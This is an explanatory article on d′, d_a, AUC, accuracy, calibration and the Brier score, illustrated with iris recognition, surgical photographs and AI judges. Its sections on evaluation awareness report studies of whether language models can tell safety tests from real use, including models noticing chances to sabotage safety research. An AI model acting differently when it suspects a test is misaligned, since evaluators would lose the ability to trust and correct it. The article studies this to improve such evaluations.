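In iris recognition, the score is the Hamming distance, the share of bits that differ between the digital codes of two eye images, so a lower score means a better match. The University of Cambridge's *Decision Environment for Iris Recognition*, a page about the method that John Daugman invented, defines "decidability" as the distance between the means divided by the square root of the average variance, which is the same as d_a. About 10% of the bits typically differ between two images of the same eye, compared with about 45% for different eyes after the software has rotated the images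 to find the closest match.

AUC would be nearly useless for comparing good iris systems because their two groups barely overlap. *How Iris Recognition Works* (Daugman, 2004) reports 9.1 million comparisons between different irises, in which the smallest distance was 0.334. If every pair of different eyes in a sample is less similar than every matching pair, the AUC is exactly 1, which converts to an infinite d′. Decidability remains finite, so it can still show whether a new camera has moved the groups further apart.

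The risk of a false match depends on the extreme edge of the distribution, and d_a is of little use for estimating it unless the distribution's shape is known. Daugman estimates this risk from a fitted curve instead. The distances between different irises closely follow the distribution of the fraction of heads in 249 tosses of a fair coin, so the chance of a distance of 0.333 or less is about one in 16 million.

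Reporting both d′ and AUC lets readers check whether the bell-curve assumption is reasonable. *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs* (Lin, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2026) reports both for software that judges, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether photographs taken before and after facial surgery have similar lighting, focus and pose. The positive group, 134 real before-and-after pairs, had a mean score of 0.504 and a standard deviation of 0.126. The negative group, 134 pairs of unrelated patients from different publications, had a mean of 0.261 and a standard deviation of 0.099.

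The study's d′, again calculated with the root mean square of the two groups' standard deviations, was 2.15. If both groups' scores were normally distributed, that would correspond to an AUC of 0.936. The measured AUC was 0.928, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.07, so the shape of the distributions makes little difference here. The choice of denominator matters more. Dividing by the negative group's standard deviation alone would give a d′ of about 2.5, and dividing by the positive group's would give about 1.9.

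Lin and colleagues also paired each of 309 photographs with itself. All of these pairs scored 0.990, with a standard deviation of zero. By the same formula, d′ would be about 5.5 between these pairs and the real before-and-after pairs, and about 10 between them and the unrelated pairs. Lin and colleagues chose not to report such values, because a d′ calculated against a group with no spread only rescales the difference between the means. When one standard deviation is zero, the root mean square is the other one divided by √2. Glass's delta would be infinite if the identical pairs were the reference group, however small the difference in means. The zero spread also results from the test's design, since the software has no differences to detect between a photograph and itself. It doesn't show how much scores would vary between two separate photographs taken under the same conditions.

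## Why can D-prime be high when accuracy is low?

d′ depends on how far apart two groups' scores are, while accuracy also depends on where someone has put the threshold. A badly placed threshold can waste almost all of a high d′. Accuracy depends on the base rate too, so a classifier that never finds a single positive case can still be 99% accurate.

### The highest accuracy that a given d′ allows

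Suppose that both groups follow bell curves of the same width and contain the same number of cases. The midpoint between the groups is then d′/2 standard deviations below the positive mean and d′/2 above the negative mean. A threshold with criterion c is c standard deviations above that midpoint, so a classifier gets a share Φ(d′/2 − c) of the positives right and a share Φ(d′/2 + c) of the negatives. With equal groups, accuracy is the average of the two:

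accuracy = ½ × [Φ(d′/2 − c) + Φ(d′/2 + c)]

The best value of c is 0, because the two curves cross at the midpoint. Above it, positives outnumber negatives at every score, so raising the threshold loses more hits than it prevents false alarms. Below it, negatives outnumber positives, so lowering the threshold adds more false alarms than hits. Setting c to 0 gives the ceiling:

best accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

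The maximum accuracy for a d′ of 2 is therefore Φ(1), or 84%. The maximum is 69% for a d′ of 1, 93% for 3 and 98% for 4.

If the threshold is far enough from the midpoint, the classifier gives nearly every case the same answer, which is right half the time. So for a given d′, accuracy can be anywhere between 50% and the ceiling. Under the same assumptions about the curves, an accuracy of 84% on equal groups means d′ is at least 2, but an accuracy of 58% is compatible with any d′ above about 0.4.

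### A threshold in the wrong place

Here is the 70/50 classifier at five thresholds, with a d′ of 2 throughout:

| Threshold | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −3 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 51% |
| 40 | −2 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 58% |
| 60 | 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84% |
| 80 | 2 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 90 | 3 | 2.3% | under 0.1% | 51% |

With the threshold at 40, the classifier catches nearly every positive but also flags 84% of the negatives. At 80, it flags almost no negatives but misses 84% of the positives. Accuracy is the same at both thresholds, so only c shows whether the threshold is too low or too high. The standard formula for c uses only the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. At 80, c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2 = −[(−1) + (−3)]/2 = 2.

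Scores that look like probabilities invite this mistake, because 0.5 seems the natural cut-off. Imagine a detector that gives positives an average of 0.95 and negatives an average of 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. Its d′ is 0.20/0.05 = 4. But a cut-off of 0.5 is nine standard deviations below the positive mean and five below the negative mean, so the detector calls practically everything positive and is right 50% of the time. The midpoint is 0.85, which makes c equal to (0.5 − 0.85)/0.05 = −7. Moving the cut-off to 0.85 would raise the accuracy to about 98% without changing the detector at all. (Real probabilities can't exceed 1, so the positive group could not follow this bell curve exactly, but the 50% figure only requires that nearly all scores exceed 0.5.)

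Calculating d′ from this detector's yes and no answers would hide how well its scores separate the two groups. In any test of ordinary size, its hit rate and false-alarm rate would both be 100%, and the z-score of 100% is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov report that most researchers assume a d′ of 0 in such cases, even though this detector's scores give a d′ of 4. A researcher who suspects a badly placed threshold needs the scores, or at least answers at a less extreme threshold.

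The right fix for low accuracy depends on whether the cause is the threshold or poor separation. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this usually happens because the inspectors become less willing to call an item faulty, so remedies aimed at their ability to see faults would fail. They also describe a radiologist who pointed out in 1949 that colleagues sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Different thresholds were part of the reason, and radiologists were later instructed to go through all the images with a liberal criterion and then re-examine the positive ones with a conservative one.

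### When positives are rare

The best threshold moves away from the midpoint when one group is larger or one kind of error costs more, unless the two effects cancel out. For bell curves of equal width, Landy's rule is

best threshold = midpoint + (σ/d′) × ln(R)

where σ is the standard deviation and R is the number of negatives per positive, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to the cost of a miss. If one case in a hundred is positive and the costs are equal, R is 99 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. The best threshold for the 70/50 classifier is then 60 + 5 × 4.6 = 83, which gives c = 2.3. Here are the results of three rules for 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive:

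| Rule | Positives found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer no | 0 | 0 | 99.00% |
| Threshold of 83 | 10 | 5 | 99.05% |
| Threshold of 60 | 84 | 1,571 | 84.1% |

The most accurate threshold misses 90 of the 100 positives and makes only five fewer mistakes than a rule that always answers no, whatever the score. That rule has a d′ of 0 because it gives the same answer to both groups. The threshold of 60 finds 84 of the positives, but it is 15 points less accurate than always answering no.

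The best of these rules depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a positive is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, R falls to 1 and the best threshold returns to 60. A hospital screening for a treatable cancer might well accept 1,571 extra examinations to find 84 tumours, even though this lowers accuracy.

When positives are rare, accuracy also makes very different classifiers look alike. Here is the best accuracy for several values of d′, with the threshold chosen to maximise accuracy each time:

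| d′ | Best accuracy, half of cases positive | Best accuracy, 1% of cases positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.00% |
| 1 | 69% | 99.00% |
| 2 | 84% | 99.05% |
| 3 | 93% | 99.37% |
| 4 | 98% | 99.72% |

Balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of positives and negatives classified correctly, removes the effect of the base rate but still depends on the threshold.

When the base rate changes, people typically move their thresholds in the right direction, but not as far as they should according to the theory. Landy describes this as the typical finding and calls it "conservatism". *Represented but misread* (2026) gave language models a stated base rate and measured how far their judgements about texts shifted, in log-odds. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, shifted too little, like people, but some post-trained models shifted too much. With one wording, the base version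 of Google's Gemma 3 4B shifted by 0.16, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2, while the post-trained version shifted by 5.61, which multiplies them by about 270. With another wording, the post-trained version shifted by 10.65.

The same paper tested whether attempts to change a model's response bias leave d′ unchanged. In 14 usable comparisons, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while d′ shifted reliably in three. The average shift in d′ across all 14 was 0.10. This is decent support for treating the criterion and d′ as separate in language models, although the separation isn't perfect. Because the wording of the prompt helps set the criterion, a model has no single criterion of its own.

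### Can a model tell a test from real use?

Safety researchers test how AI models behave before release. The results are less informative if a model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model's output so often mentioned being tested. To measure evaluation awareness, researchers show a model transcripts from tests and from real use and ask which is which. The tests are the positive group, so a false alarm is a real conversation that the model labels as a test.

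Igor Ivanov compared several ways of measuring whether models can tell tests from real use, using 976 transcripts, half from published benchmarks and half from real users. When he asked five models directly, four labelled most of the tests correctly but also labelled most of the real prompts as tests. When he instead searched the models' written reasoning for signs of suspicion, almost every transcript counted as real use. Either method can give an accuracy close to 50% whether or not the models can tell the transcripts apart.

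However, a model with a liberal criterion can also have a low d′. Suppose a model labels 95% of the tests as tests, but also labels 75% of the real prompts as tests. Its accuracy on equal groups is 60%, c is −1.2 and d′ is 0.97. A neutral threshold would raise the accuracy to only 69%, so the model has a badly placed threshold and also separates the groups rather poorly.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the interaction served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated an evaluation. AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the scores followed bell curves, those AUCs would correspond to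 d′ values of 1.0 and 1.7, and to maximum accuracies of 69% and 81%. This is only a rough approximation, because the score has at most six possible values.

Scores were high for both groups. Three leading models gave average scores above 0.83 to the benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined. In a separate experiment on the openings of real coding conversations, the averages were between 0.57 and 0.72, depending on which model wrote the reply. This is a milder form of the problem with the detector whose means were 0.95 and 0.75, and a cut-off of 0.5 would again produce many false alarms.

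Li and colleagues chose AUC over accuracy at a fixed threshold for this reason. Asking a model whether a conversation is a test may itself make the model more likely to classify it as one. If the question raises every score by the same amount, the transcripts stay in the same order, so AUC doesn't change, and neither does d′. But accuracy would change. For the 70/50 classifier, adding 20 points to every score while keeping the threshold at 60 has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 40, and accuracy falls from 84% to 58%.

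Li and colleagues admit that this defence is partial, because the question might raise the scores of ambiguous real conversations more than those of obvious tests. In the 70/50 example, raising only the negative scores by 10 points would halve d′. An uneven effect is also likely because scores can't go above 1 and many of the tests already score 1, so only the lower-scoring transcripts can rise.

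The choice of transcripts can also change the result. Every judge in *EvalDetectBench* rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those written by other models, and the writer explained about 11% of the variation in scores. A sample with more Claude conversations would therefore make the same judge look better at spotting tests. A measure that ignores the threshold can't correct for this, because the set of real conversations has changed. Li and colleagues raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.07 by partly adjusting for the writer.

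### Comparing transcripts in pairs

Researchers can avoid the threshold by showing a model one transcript of each kind and asking which is the test. Wixted recommends this forced-choice design to anyone who wants to measure performance without much theory, because the condition with the higher percent correct will then also have the higher d′. Some bias remains, because people often favour one position. Randomising the order stops this preference from biasing the results towards either kind of transcript, but a strong preference will still lower accuracy.

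Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used both designs. Their real transcripts came from staff at the UK AI Security Institute using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They had a model summarise the tasks in those transcripts and ran the same tasks in a simulation, so that the two sets would differ in realism but not in subject. When models judged one transcript at a time, they labelled real and simulated transcripts as tests at similar rates. Similar rates imply a d′ near 0, however high they are. When models judged pairs, most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4. Here accuracy was low because the models could not tell the two apart. They did much better when the simulation gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, often because they noticed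 how high the stakes were.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario to test another. The researchers paired these simulated audits with real conversations and asked the tested model which was more realistic. They then tried to make the audits more convincing by having a copy of the tested model criticise each step and choose the most realistic version. In the table, d′ is √2 × z(share correct).

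| Model | Pairs correct, ordinary audits | d′ | Pairs correct, refined audits | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 1.8 | 74% | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 2.9 | 93% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 3.3 | 94% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86% | 1.5 | 77% | 1.0 |

Refinement appears about three times as effective on Sonnet 4.6 as on GPT-5.5 when measured in percentages, which dropped by 16 and 5 points. In d′, the drops are about 0.9 and 1.1. The percentages understate the change for GPT-5.5 because they are close to 100%, where the same change in d′ produces a smaller change in the percentage. However, the d′ of 3.3 is imprecise, because a true share anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5% would give a value between 3.1 and 3.6.

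When prompted to compare pairs, GPT-5.5 picked out the audit in 99% of them, but during ordinary audits it very rarely mentioned that it might be in a test. Anyone relying on those remarks alone would conclude that it almost never notices. This looks like a very high d′ combined with a very conservative criterion, though a model might also recognise a test and have no reason to mention it. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on evaluation awareness and the prompted comparison as closer to an upper bound.

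### The case for accuracy

Accuracy is still useful because a system in use has a threshold, and its users get the decisions that threshold produces. A fraud filter with a d′ of 4 is useless if it blocks every payment. Its high d′ means that simply moving the threshold would improve it, but someone has to notice the problem and have enough labelled cases to find the right threshold. Landy cites evidence that people are poor at choosing a threshold when one group is much more common than the other, and a threshold that worked last year may be wrong after a software update shifts the scores. Accuracy reflects all of these failures when it is measured at the actual threshold on a realistic mix of cases. If the two kinds of error are about equally bad, it's the right number for deciding whether to keep the system as it is.

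d′ is more useful before that decision, when someone can still move the threshold. A developer choosing between two filters should usually prefer the one with a d′ of 4 and a bad cut-off to the one with a d′ of 1 and a perfect cut-off, because fixing a cut-off is much easier than improving the scores.

Evaluation awareness is unusual because the researchers running the tests want models to fail at telling tests from real use. Ivanov argues in an online comment that it isn't so bad if models expect to be tested all the time, as long as they can't tell the difference. A model that suspects a test everywhere has no reason to behave differently in an actual one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, applies a similar standard. It compares how often models suspect an evaluation in simulated conversations and in real traffic, and finds that the rates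 are similar, while those for traditional evaluations differ from real traffic.

I would be reluctant to rely on the argument for accuracy. The argument is that a model that can separate tests from real use but treats both as tests is harmless for now, because its behaviour doesn't depend on the difference.

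## Why can a confident classifier score higher than a better calibrated one?

With a threshold of 0.5, accuracy counts a correct answer the same whether the score was 0.51 or 0.99. A d′ calculated from means is higher when the groups' mean scores are far apart and the scores within each group are close together. A classifier that gives nearly every case 0.99 or 0.01 can therefore have a higher d′ than one that makes fewer mistakes but gives less extreme scores.

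Overconfidence generally does not raise d_a, the form of d′ that divides by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. The calibrated probability gives the highest d_a that any score based on the same evidence can reach, as long as the calibration assumes groups of equal size. Exaggerating that probability lowers d_a. Confident classifiers do sometimes score higher than better calibrated ones, but for other reasons.

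### One mistake against none

Suppose two classifiers score the same 50 positives and 50 negatives. The confident one uses only two scores, 0.99 and 0.01, and makes one mistake, giving 0.99 to a negative case. The less confident one spreads its scores evenly from 0.55 to 0.95 for positives and from 0.05 to 0.45 for negatives, and makes no mistakes.

| | Bold | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 100 cases | 1 | 0 |
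| Mean score of positives | 0.990 | 0.750 |
| Mean score of negatives | 0.030 | 0.250 |
| Standard deviation of positives | 0 | 0.115 |
| Standard deviation of negatives | 0.137 | 0.115 |
| d_a | 9.9 | 4.3 |

For the bold classifier, the root mean square of the two standard deviations is √((0² + 0.137²)/2) = 0.097, and 0.960/0.097 = 9.9.

The bold classifier's advantage comes from giving all 50 positives exactly the same score. The hesitant classifier's positives vary between 0.55 and 0.95, and d_a counts this as spread even though none of it leads to an error. If the bold classifier used less extreme scores, 0.60 and 0.40 instead of 0.99 and 0.01, its d_a would still be 9.9, because shifting and rescaling all the scores together doesn't change d_a.

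The bold classifier is also the better calibrated of the two. It is 99% confident in every answer and right 99% of the time. The hesitant classifier has an average confidence of 75% and is right every time, so it is badly underconfident. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proposes a calibration measure that adds up 1/(1 − confidence) for every mistake and divides by the number of cases. A calibrated classifier should get about 1, an overconfident one more and an underconfident one less. The bold classifier gets exactly 1, and the hesitant one gets 0.

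Underconfidence is easy to correct with labelled cases. Every case the hesitant classifier scores above 0.5 is positive, so calibration would turn those scores into 1 and the rest into 0, and d_a would become infinite. The hesitant classifier's scores are therefore better evidence of which group a case belongs to than the confident classifier's, but they understate the strength of that evidence.

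### Why exaggeration does not raise d_a

Suppose a classifier has some evidence about each case and can turn it into a score by any rule. It could report a probability, exaggerate it, round it, or just answer yes or no. Half of the cases are positive, and each case is labeled 1 if positive and 0 if negative. Below, we derive the score with the highest d_a.

1. Let Δ be the gap between the group means and W the average of the two variances, so that d_a = Δ/√W. Over all cases together, the variance of the scores is W + Δ²/4, because the gap adds to the spread within the groups. The covariance between score and label is Δ/4, and the variance of the label is 1/4. The correlation between score and label is therefore r = Δ / (2√(W + Δ²/4)) = d_a / √(d_a² + 4).
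2. Turning this around gives d_a = 2r / √(1 − r²). This rises whenever r rises, so the score with the highest correlation with the label also has the highest d_a.
3. Let p be the calibrated probability, the share of positives among cases with the same evidence. Any score g is constant among those cases, while the label averages p. The covariance of g with the label therefore equals its covariance with p, which can't exceed the standard deviation of g multiplied by that of p. Dividing by the standard deviations of g and the label shows that r can't exceed SD(p)/SD(label). The probability p reaches this limit, and so do shifted or stretched copies of it, but nothing else does.
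4. For p itself, the covariance with the label equals the variance of p. If s is the gap between the group means of p, it follows that both s and r² equal four times that variance. Putting r² = s into step 2 gives the maximum:

highest d_a = 2√(s / (1 − s))

The general form of step 3 goes back to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. *On Conditional Correlations* (Yu, 2018) gives the formula for the highest correlation. Step 3 covers every function of the evidence, including those that change the order of the cases.

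The bold classifier already has its maximum d_a. Of the 51 cases it scored 0.99, 50 are positive, so their calibrated probability in this sample is 0.980. For the other 49 cases, it is 0. With these probabilities, the group means differ by 0.961, which gives a d_a of 2√(0.961/0.039) = 9.9. Shifting and stretching can turn any two scores into any other two without changing d_a, so a classifier that gives only two answers can't change its d_a by making its scores more or less extreme.

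### The same evidence reported six ways

Suppose positives and negatives are equally common, their evidence follows bell curves of the same width, and the best cutoff classifies 90% of cases correctly. Then d′ is 2 × z(0.90) = 2.56. The log-odds that a case is positive equal d′ times the number of standard deviations the case lies above the midpoint between the two curves. These log-odds average 3.28 for positives and −3.28 for negatives, with a standard deviation of 2.56 in both groups.

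Converting the log-odds into probabilities and averaging numerically gives a mean of 0.854 for positives and 0.146 for negatives, with a standard deviation of 0.227 in each group. Dividing the gap of 0.709 by 0.227 gives 3.12, and so does the formula, 2√(0.709/0.291). Here are the results for this and five other ways of reporting the same evidence:

| Score | Gap between group means | d_a | √2 × z(AUC) |
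|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 6.57 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Hedged probabilities (log-odds halved) | 0.56 | 3.00 | 2.56 |
| Calibrated probabilities | 0.71 | 3.12 | 2.56 |
| Exaggerated probabilities (log-odds doubled) | 0.77 | 3.03 | 2.56 |
| Yes or no only, as 1 or 0 | 0.80 | 2.67 | 1.81 |
| Probabilities calibrated to a 1% base rate | 0.33 | 1.43 | 2.56 |

Exaggeration widens the gap between the group means from 0.71 to 0.77, and to 0.80 for plain yes and no answers. But it also pushes mistakes to the wrong end of the scale, which increases the spread faster than the gap. Hedging reduces both, but the gap shrinks faster. Calibrated probabilities give a higher d-prime than log-odds because they squeeze together the nearly certain cases. For example, two positives with log-odds of 5 and 8 have probabilities of 0.993 and 0.9997.

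The last row is the clearest example of a confident classifier beating a calibrated one. In *Classifier Calibration*, Yousef, Traoré and Briguglio (2021) write the calibrated probability as a function of the score's likelihood ratio and the base rate. On the log-odds scale, the base rate only adds a constant. Going from equal groups to one positive in a hundred subtracts ln(99), or about 4.6, from every case's log-odds.

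After that subtraction, nearly all negatives have probabilities close to 0, with a mean of 0.007. The positives are scattered over the whole scale, with a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.32. A screening programme for a rare disease could use these probabilities as they are, since 20% of the people given a risk of 20% would have the disease. Yet their d_a is about half that of a crude version that replaces each probability with a yes or no, using the point where the two curves cross as the threshold. This doesn't contradict the proof, which is about probabilities calibrated to groups of equal size. Multiplying the odds by 99 before calculating d_a would restore the 3.12.

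### When the confident classifier wins

A calibrated classifier can score lower than its rival because the base rate is different or because the rival hedges, as in the example of the hesitant classifier. If the log-odds in the table shrank to far below half their size, d_a would fall towards 2.56, which is lower than the yes-or-no version's score.

People hedge in this way too. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, found that forecasters tended to say 0.5 when they felt they knew little about the event, but how much they thought they knew was only slightly related to how good their forecasts were. A forecast near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster lacks information.

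When the two groups are equal in size, two classifiers can also both be perfectly calibrated but differ in how their certainty is spread across cases. For example, one classifier might be certain and correct on half of the cases and give the rest a probability of 0.5. Another might be 80% sure of every answer and right 80% of the time.

| | Certain about half, guessing on the rest | Always 80% sure |
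|---|---|---|
| Scores of positives | Half at 1, half at 0.5 | 80% at 0.8, 20% at 0.2 |
| Gap between group means | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Standard deviation in each group | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| d_a | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 80% |

The classifier that is always 80% sure has the higher accuracy, while the one that is certain about half the cases has the higher d_a and AUC. Accuracy is the right measure for choosing between them if a machine has to decide every case alone and both kinds of error are equally bad. If a person can take over the uncertain cases, the second classifier is more useful, because it makes no mistakes on the half it keeps. The first has no subset of cases on which its error rate is below 20%.

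Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, make the same point with two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night, while the other performs better overall but fails at random. They consider the first one safer because a human can take over at night. So the better calibrated of two language models can have the lower d_a, as has happened in at least one study.

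A confident classifier can score higher by luck in a small test. If the bold classifier never misses a positive and has a true false-alarm rate of 2%, it has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in a test with 50 negatives, which would make its d_a infinite. It has a 37% chance of making one mistake, for a d_a of 9.9, and a 26% chance of making at least two, for a d_a of 6.9 or less. The proof doesn't rule out this kind of luck, because it applies to the whole population of cases or to probabilities calibrated on the test sample itself.

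Finally, the proof fails if the formula uses only one group's spread. The probabilities calibrated to a 1% base rate have a d_a of 1.4, but their negatives have a standard deviation of only 0.034. Glass's delta, which here divides the difference in means by the negatives' standard deviation, is therefore 0.330/0.034, or about 9.7. Using the odds p/(1 − p) as the score raises Glass's delta to 26.7 and lowers d_a to 0.05, though the evidence is the same. Anyone who sees a very large d′ for a set of probabilities should check which standard deviation is in the denominator.

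### Slope and scatter in the Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, measures the quality of probabilities directly. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25.

Yates showed that the Brier score is made up of a few simpler quantities. *The Covariance Decomposition of the Probability Score* (1995), which applied the method to forecasts by doctors and patients, calls the main ones bias, slope and scatter. The slope is the gap between the average forecast for positives and for negatives. The scatter is the average variance of the forecasts within the two groups, weighted by their size. The bias is the difference between the average forecast and the base rate. When the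 groups are equal in size, the decomposition simplifies to

Brier score = (1 − slope)²/4 + scatter + bias²

and d_a is the slope divided by the square root of the scatter. D-prime therefore combines two of the three components and leaves out the bias.

| Classifier | Slope | Scatter | Bias | Brier score | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.960 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 9.9 |
| Hesitant | 0.500 | 0.013 | 0 | 0.076 | 4.3 |
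| 0.6 for every positive, 0.4 for every negative | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | Infinite |

The bold classifier also has a better Brier score than the hesitant one, despite the mistake. The third classifier has the best d_a and the worst Brier score. Yates treats such a forecaster as having perfect foresight but attaching the wrong numbers to it. Someone who can relabel the answers will find d_a more useful, but the Brier score is better for a patient who takes "60%" literally.

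For probabilities calibrated to equal groups, the Brier score is (1 − s)/4, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as d_a. The classifier that is certain about half of the cases has a Brier score of 0.125, and the one that is 80% confident throughout has a score of 0.16. With equal groups, the Brier score and d_a can rank two classifiers differently only if at least one of them is miscalibrated.

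A calibrated forecaster with imperfect evidence has to give different probabilities to different positives, because some look more obviously positive than others. With groups of equal size, the scatter of a calibrated forecast is s(1 − s)/4, which is zero only when the forecaster knows everything or nothing. Yates interprets scatter as a sign that the forecaster is responding to things unrelated to the event, which is too harsh when the evidence is imperfect.

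*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) splits the Brier score differently, into three parts. The first is the squared difference between the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes, the second depends on how far the correlation between them falls short of 1, and the third is the squared bias. When the groups are the same size, d_a depends only on the correlation. Two-thirds of the hesitant classifier's Brier score comes from the first part, because its forecasts vary too little, and d_a does not measure this.

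Hebling Vieira gives equal standard deviations of forecasts and outcomes as a condition for a perfect forecast. When the evidence is imperfect, a calibrated forecast has only r times the standard deviation of the outcomes, where r is the correlation between the two. Stretching the forecasts to match the outcomes' spread would make them overconfident.

The Brier score also depends on the base rate. In an example from Yates, one diagnostician scores 0.13 and another 0.23, so the first seems better. But only 10% of the first diagnostician's patients had the disease, compared with 45% of the second's. Giving every patient their group's percentage as the probability of disease would have scored 0.09 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, so the first diagnostician did worse than this baseline and the second did slightly better. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that this dependence also makes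 Brier scores inconvenient for comparing language models with different success rates.

### Measures that use only the gap

Tjur (2009), in *Coefficients of Determination in Logistic Regression Models*, proposed using the slope alone as a "coefficient of discrimination" for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. Stat-Ease's *Tjur R-Squared* defines it as the average fitted probability among the cases where the event happened minus the average among the rest. A value of 0 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination.

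According to Statistical Horizons, Tjur also showed that the coefficient is the average of two versions of R², a measure of how much variation a model explains. For calibrated probabilities it equals r², so the formula above converts it into d_a when the groups are the same size. A coefficient of 0.5 becomes 2.0, and 0.36 becomes 1.5. The conversion fails for miscalibrated scores. It would give the hesitant classifier, whose slope is 0.5, a d_a of 2.0, but the actual value is 4.3.

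Medical researchers have used the increase in slope, which they call the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI), to judge whether a new blood test or gene improves a prediction model. Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, argue that the IDI is unsafe because poorly calibrated models can appear better. In their simulations, even the model that generated the data could appear to improve without any new information. They contrast the IDI with AUC and the Brier score, which nobody can inflate in this way, by accident or on purpose.

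In the table of six scores, replacing calibrated probabilities with yes and no answers raises the gap between the means from 0.71 to 0.80, although it throws information away. But d_a falls from 3.12 to 2.67, because it also accounts for the spread. Dividing by the spread therefore protects against exaggeration, but only for probabilities calibrated to groups of equal size. At a 1% base rate, the same replacement would raise d_a from 1.4 to 2.7, so Hilden and Gerds's objection would apply to d_a as well.

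Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, is a little less critical of the IDI, noting that it behaves like a rescaled Brier score in very large samples and that the false improvements often occur when models are badly calibrated. Cook also passes on a suggestion to recalibrate the models before comparing them, if the aim is to find out what a single new measurement adds. The same advice works for d_a, except that the models should be recalibrated to equal groups.

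### Two AI judges

Language models now often act as judges that score other models' output, and some judges use the ends of the scale much more than others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied whether training a model to write insecure code makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the models' answers from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned with human values. As a check on Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 100 of the same answers, 51 from models trained on insecure code and 49 from models trained on secure code.

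| Judge | Scores of exactly 0 or 10 | Mean, insecure code | Mean, secure code | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81% | 3.50 | 2.96 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 4.87 | 3.84 | 1.04 |

GPT-4.1-mini used the extreme scores twice as often, but the gap between its group means was only half as large. Extreme scores increase the gap only if high ones go mainly to one group and low ones to the other. Here, both groups seem to have received many of both kinds.

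Schreiber and Goldstein don't report standard deviations for the two groups, so we can't calculate d′ exactly, but their published figures do set limits. If 81 of 100 scores are 0 or 10 and the average is 3.23, the standard deviation must be at least 4.1, so GPT-4.1-mini's d_a is at most about 0.13. No standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10 can exceed 5, so Claude Haiku 4.5's d_a is at least about 0.21. So the judge with more moderate scores separated the groups better in this sample, however one measures it.

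I would not read much more into the comparison. Both values are tiny, and with about 50 answers per group they could easily be due to chance. Both judges also gave higher scores to the models trained on insecure code, the opposite of what the study found for the models that became misaligned. The researchers had picked the 100 answers to cover low, middle and high scores about equally, and had pooled models that became misaligned with models that didn't. The judges agreed moderately well, and the sample was suitable for testing that, but not for measuring how far apart the two kinds of model are.

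### Calculating d′ on log-odds

To compare two classifiers without rewarding or penalizing confidence, a researcher can convert the probabilities into log-odds before computing d-prime, which removes the effect of the most common kind of exaggeration.

Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfident classifiers, divides every log-odds by the same number, called the temperature. A probability of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6, so a temperature of 2 reduces the log-odds to 2.3, which is a probability of 0.91. Adjusting for a new base rate adds the same constant to every log-odds. Neither adjustment changes a d′ calculated from log-odds. In the table of six scores, all the probabilities except the yes-or-no answers would have a d′ of 2.56 if it were calculated this way.

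Overconfidence is often large enough for this to matter. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven models that read both images and text whether content was unsafe, and calculated each model's probability of answering "unsafe". With a typical wording of the question, average confidence was 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points higher than accuracy, depending on the model and benchmark. These scores were worse than giving every item a probability of 0.5, as measured by log-likelihood, a standard measure of probability quality.

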